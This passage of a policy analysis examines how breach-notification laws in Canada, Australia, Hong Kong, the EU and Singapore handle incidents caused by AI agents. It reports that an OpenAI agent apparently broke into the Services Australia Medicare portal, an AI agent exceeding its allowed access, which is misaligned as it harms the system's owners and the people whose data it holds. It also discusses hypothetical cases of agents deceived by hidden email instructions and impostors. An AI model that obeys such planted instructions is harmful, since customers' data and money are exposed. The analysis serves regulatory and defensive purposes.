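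No Australian law appears to have required OpenAI to tell the agency sooner. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged that they could choose whether to notify the authorities, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic Tell Australia They Would Welcome Data Breach Rules* (2026). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had been "trying to come up with a standard to apply".

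Australia's reporting duties don't fit a company whose agent breaks into someone else's system. The Cyber Security Act 2024 requires businesses to report ransomware payments but makes sharing information about significant cyber incidents voluntary (Australian Government, 2024). Other mandatory reports come from those responsible for critical infrastructure, and OpenAI did not run the portal.

The Privacy Act requires an organisation to assess a suspected breach of personal information, normally within 30 days. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* reports that a 2023 internal audit found the agency was not finishing its assessments on time. In this case there was probably nothing to notify under the Act, because the agent apparently obtained no personal information. Even if it had taken patient records, Services Australia could not have started an assessment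 until it learned of the break-in, 84 days after it happened.

Breach laws usually require the organisation that was attacked to notify, since few attackers would report themselves. This works badly when a company's own AI agent carries out the attack and the company finds the evidence while the victim is unaware of the breach.

The government ordered a review in September. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department (PM&C), found the timeliness and method of OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate" and recommended that the government consider requiring AI safety incidents to be reported within a set time. The government accepted all 18 recommendations on 10 November. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that these include exploring legal protections for developers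 that report incidents and near misses, and a possible criminal offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model.

The government also plans an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for not reporting cyber incidents "rapidly", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government expects to introduce the legislation in 2027. This duty would have applied to OpenAI whether or not the agent took personal data, but the announcement didn't specify how many hours a company would have to report or what it must know before the deadline starts to run.

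## Ways to change the definitions

Legislators and regulators could settle most of the doubtful cases by rewording a definition. Canada, Australia and Hong Kong already define a breach of personal data in ways that leave companies less room to dispute whether one occurred than EU or US state law does.

### Canada, where a missing safeguard is enough

PIPEDA, Canada's federal privacy law for businesses, defines a breach as the loss or unauthorised disclosure of personal information, or unauthorised access to it. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *What you need to know about mandatory reporting of breaches*, the loss, disclosure or access must result from a breach of the organisation's security safeguards "or from a failure to establish those safeguards".

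In Incident B, an office assistant follows an instruction hidden in an email and sends 600 customers' records to a stranger. The company's main excuse is that its security held and the model made a mistake. It can at least argue this under the GDPR, but the excuse fails in Canada because the last part of the Canadian definition also covers a failure to establish safeguards. If no safeguard broke, the company had none that could stop its assistant from sending customer records to an unknown address.

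A Canadian company that relies on the second half comes close to admitting that it failed to protect its customers. If it fears a lawsuit, it might therefore hesitate to report a breach, although knowingly failing to report one is an offence. In the EU, a company can report a breach without admitting anything about the quality of its security.

In Incident A, an AI support agent changes the email addresses on 1,000 accounts at the request of impostors. PIPEDA requires companies to protect data against unauthorised modification, but its definition of a breach doesn't mention modification. Under that definition, no breach occurs until the agent reveals account details or an impostor logs in.

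The Government of Canada's *Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act* (2000) requires companies to report a breach if it creates a "real risk of significant harm" to even one person. It counts humiliation and damage to relationships as significant harm, along with financial loss and identity theft. A debt adviser whose AI agent leaked notes on why clients fell behind on their bills would probably have to report the leak in Canada, but not in California, New York or Maine.

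### Australia, where no security failure is needed

Australia's Privacy Act covers "unauthorised access to, or unauthorised disclosure of" personal information, and loss of that information if it is likely to lead to either. A company must notify if serious harm to someone is likely. The definition doesn't separately require a breach of security, so the company in Incident B could only dispute whether the access or disclosure was "unauthorised".

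In Australia, the argument that a disclosure was authorised because the assistant had permission to send email would probably fail. The regulator's guidance treats a disclosure as unauthorised if the Privacy Act doesn't permit it, regardless of the assistant's permissions. HIPAA has a similar rule for American patient records.

Australia's definition also omits alteration, so it doesn't cover Incident A until an impostor gets into an account or sees its contents. If the company acts quickly enough to prevent serious harm, it doesn't have to notify anyone.

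### Hong Kong, where the regulator mentions deception

Baker McKenzie notes that Hong Kong's Personal Data (Privacy) Ordinance doesn't define a data breach. The working definition comes from the Privacy Commissioner's office. Its *Guidance on Data Breach Handling and Data Breach Notifications* (2023) defines one as a suspected or actual breach of security that exposes data to the risk of "unauthorised or accidental access, processing, erasure, loss or use".

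One of the guidance's examples is disclosure to a third party "who obtained the data by deception", which describes Incident B almost exactly. The example concerns how the third party got the data, and the stranger got the data by a trick, so it applies even if a company objects that nobody can deceive a language model. The guidance also lists misconduct by staff with valid access rights as a common cause of breaches, so an incident can be a breach even when the login was valid.

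Incident A also fits, because the Ordinance's definition of processing includes amending data and a risk of unauthorised access is enough. The company therefore can't wait to see whether an impostor logs in.

The weakness is that companies don't have to report any of this. PCPD's *Data Breaches* says reporting is "not mandatory under the Ordinance", and the guidance only advises companies to notify as soon as practicable. In March 2026, PCPD (2026) warned the public about OpenClaw and other agents. It advised users to give agents as little access as possible and noted that an agent might delete someone's email by mistake. It did not mention prompt injection or explain when to report an incident.

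The Hong Kong government now wants to make reporting compulsory. On 30 November 2026, it announced 18 measures in response to a run of data leaks. According to *18項強化網絡安全措施陸續推出* (2026), from the official news service 香港政府新聞網, companies would have to notify the regulator within a set time and tell the people affected. Those that broke the rules could face administrative fines. Officials plan to consult a panel of legislators on 21 December.

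The proposed duty would also apply to processors, so the vendor of the assistant in Incident B would have to report to the regulator. Under the GDPR, the vendor only has to tell its client. Canada's commissioner chose to put the reporting duty on the client alone, partly because businesses objected to both parties reporting the same breach. Hong Kong's approach would produce some duplicate reports, but a vendor that found the same planted text in several clients' mail could alert the regulator before any client noticed.

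### Defining authority by purpose

A more ambitious change would make access unauthorised whenever it is used for a purpose other than the one the owner allowed. In Incident B, the company let its assistant open customer records to serve customers, so using that access to give records to a stranger would be unauthorised even if the login was valid. No regulator or legislature appears to have proposed this for breach notification.

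Hong Kong already has a similar rule on the use of personal data. PCPD's *Privacy Commissioner’s Office (1) Follows up on Three Cases* (2026) describes three domestic workers who gave lenders their employers' personal details, such as home addresses and phone numbers, when applying for loans. The workers had obtained the details legitimately through their jobs. The regulator found that they had used the details for a new purpose without consent, a finding that did not depend on whether there had been a break-in, and sent each of them a warning letter.

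Those cases were easy because working for someone and borrowing money are obviously different purposes. An agent's purpose is often much vaguer. PCPD (2026) advises organisations to define the purposes for which an agent will process data, but a company that wanted to avoid reporting could define them very broadly. The impostors in Incident A also asked for the kind of help the support agent was there to give. The company would have to argue about whether its purpose was to change addresses or to change them only for real customers.

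The test would also cover too much. A company might have to consider whether to report a breach whenever an employee looked up a neighbour or an agent used purchase records to choose advertisements. In Van Buren, the US Supreme Court rejected a purpose test for the federal hacking law partly because it would have been too broad.

The benefit of a purpose test would be fairly small. The company in Incident B would probably lose the argument about authority anyway, and the test wouldn't add any types of data to the lists in US state laws. It could make a difference in Incident C, where a payments agent sends $2 million to a fake supplier, because DORA's reporting test for EU financial firms depends partly on whether access was unauthorised. Firms that use agents would have to write down a purpose for each one and keep it up to date.

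A simpler test would be whether the recipient was entitled to the data. Maine's rules for information brokers already treat anyone who gets access by fraud or misrepresentation as an unauthorised person. If states added that wording to their general definitions of a breach, it would settle the argument about authority in Incidents A and B, and no one would have to interpret an agent's purpose.

### Naming manipulated agents in forms and guidance

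Regulators could also mention manipulated agents in their forms and guidance without changing the law. Hong Kong's regulator didn't need a new law to add its example about deception, because the example is in guidance.

In the EU, the obvious place to make a change is the EDPB's draft notification form, which has answers for phishing and ransomware but none for a manipulated agent. An answer such as "automated system followed an outsider's instruction" would make it harder for the company in Incident B to claim that a model's mistake doesn't belong on the form. Regulators could also count these incidents, which they can't do now. A similar answer on Maine's form would have let Meta choose something more informative than "Other" for the Instagram takeovers.

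Worked examples would also help. The European Federation of Data Protection Officers' *Comments on the European data Protection Board’s Data Breach Notification Template* (2026) asks the EDPB to show how much detail it expects for common incidents, such as a misdirected email, a compromised mailbox or a lost device. None of the suggested examples involves a deceived agent, but the EDPB could easily add one. In that example, the first report might list the records the agent sent and include the fact that it had been reading outside text. A later report could confirm whether that text contained the instruction to send the records.

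This option wouldn't bring any new incident within the law, and it wouldn't help with Incident C. But it is cheap, and regulators would bear most of the cost. DLA Piper points out that national regulators don't have to adopt the EDPB's form, so the option's reach would depend on them.

The main risk is that companies will mislabel incidents, because agents often do harmful things without any attacker and a company may not know the cause when it files its first report. Craddock (2026), in *Comments on the EDPB Template [2026] for personal data breach notification*, already objects that the form requires companies to explain root causes they often don't know in the first few days. A new answer in an existing list wouldn't add another required field, and a company could still choose "to be determined" until it had found the planted text.

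### The case against wider duties

Any wider duty would produce more reports, and regulators already receive many they don't need. Craddock describes the authorities as strained and short of resources, and calls the draft form a missed opportunity to prevent over-reporting. For example, the form includes a question about whether the data were encrypted, but doesn't explain that a leak of properly encrypted data may not need a report.

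The European Federation of Data Protection Officers makes a similar complaint. It reports that regulators are unhappy with how many simple cases they receive, such as misaddressed messages and lost storage devices. It also worries that such a detailed form will encourage defensive reporting, in which companies file incomplete notifications about incidents that turn out to be harmless.

Craddock gives no figures, and the federation gives none with its complaint, but Hong Kong has published some. PCPD (2026) told legislators in January that over the previous three years it had received about 200 notifications and carried out about 400 compliance checks a year. *香港连续发生数十起黑客攻击致用户资料外泄事件，特区政府拟设强制通报及罚款机制* (李, 2026) reports 339 notifications by 29 November 2026, over 50 percent more than in the same period of 2025. Hacking accounted for 165 of them. The regulator now receives about one notification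 a day while reporting is still voluntary, so a compulsory system would need more staff even without any reports about manipulated agents.

Compulsory reporting also costs businesses money. Hong Kong planned to introduce it in 2024 but paused the plan because of the economic pressure on small businesses, according to DLA Piper (2024). Kong reports in the South China Morning Post that the revived plan may take effect in phases.

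A customer who gets a letter about every blocked attack may stop reading them and miss the one about her stolen identity number. This is a good reason to set a higher threshold for notifying customers than regulators, as the GDPR does.

These objections don't justify leaving out manipulated agents, though. Craddock uses "over-reporting" to mean reporting incidents below the legal threshold. Incident B is above it, because the stranger who tricked the assistant has the records and may well misuse them. The federation proposes shorter forms for routine cases and a way to record low-risk events without notifying anyone. Regulators could adopt both and still make clear that deceiving an agent can cause a breach. The objections are much stronger against duties that would cover new kinds of harm.

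### Extending duties to altered records and lost money

Canada, Australia and the US states could add alteration to their definitions, as Singapore's regulator, the PDPC, already has. Its *Introduction to Managing Data Breaches 2.0* defines a breach as an incident that exposes personal data to unauthorised access, use or "modification", among other risks. Under that definition, Incident A is a breach as soon as the agent changes the first address. The company could then have to warn customers before the impostors reset their passwords, when a warning is most useful.

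Every business that keeps customer accounts would bear the cost. Without a limit, the duty could also cover a clerk's typing error or a change in which an agent replaces a correct address with an invented one. Legislators could restrict the duty to cases where an outsider causes a change that helps them take over an account or receive someone else's money.

The FCC requires phone companies to alert customers automatically when someone changes the address on an account. Extending this rule to other industries might achieve more with less effort. Nobody has to decide whether there was a breach, and a customer who made the change herself can ignore the message.

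A general duty to report lost money is harder to justify. In Incident C, the $2 million belonged to the company, so no customer needs to change a password or watch for fraud. Other businesses that use the same payments agent have the most need to know. A report to an authority that could warn them would be useful, while a public notice would mostly embarrass the victim.

Such a duty would need a threshold to keep out small refund disputes. If every business had to report losses above €100,000 from a single cause, which is DORA's cost threshold, the rule would cover Incident C. It would also cover a support agent's false $40 refunds once they added up to that amount. But it would also cover a lot of ordinary invoice fraud. Legislators could avoid that by limiting the duty to AI agents, but then a company would have to report a loss if its agent paid a forged invoice and not if its accountant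 did. That distinction would be hard to defend, because the loss is the same.

### A confidential channel for near misses

Some useful information comes from events that harmed nobody. A mail filter might stop the assistant in Incident B from sending the records, or a researcher might find a flaw like EchoLeak before any attacker does. Other companies could protect themselves if they heard about these events, but a company that fears bad publicity has little reason to tell them.

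American aviation has had a confidential channel for such reports since 1976. Pilots and other staff report mistakes and close calls to NASA, which removes the names and publishes the lessons. The aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise people for unintentional violations that they report promptly.

Governments have started to consider related ideas for AI and cybersecurity. After the Medicare break-in, Australia's government agreed to explore legal protections for developers that report near misses. Hong Kong plans, in the first half of 2027, to create a way for organisations to share threat intelligence, according to 香港政府新聞網. Canadian law already requires a company that notifies customers of a breach to tell other organisations that could reduce the harm, such as its payment processor. That duty doesn't cover near misses, and it doesn't clearly require a company to warn an agent's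 vendor so that the vendor can protect its other clients.

A confidential reporting channel would be particularly useful for Incident C. If outsiders took smaller sums from many companies by deceiving the same brand of payments agent, short reports sent to one place would reveal the pattern.

The organisation running the channel would bear much of the cost, because it would need staff who could test the planted text. Vendors would also have to spend time on reports, since they see attacks on many clients. An assistant that reads a company's mail may receive hostile text every day, so the channel would soon have too many reports to handle if companies reported every failed attempt. It would make sense to accept only reports of attacks that got past at least one control. The reports would have to be kept secure, since many would contain text that still worked on other companies' agents.

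A company might also try to avoid a required notice by reporting Incident B through the confidential channel and telling its 600 customers nothing. The law would have to make clear that a confidential report doesn't replace a notification or extend its deadline. The aviation system has a comparable limit, since NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names still attached.
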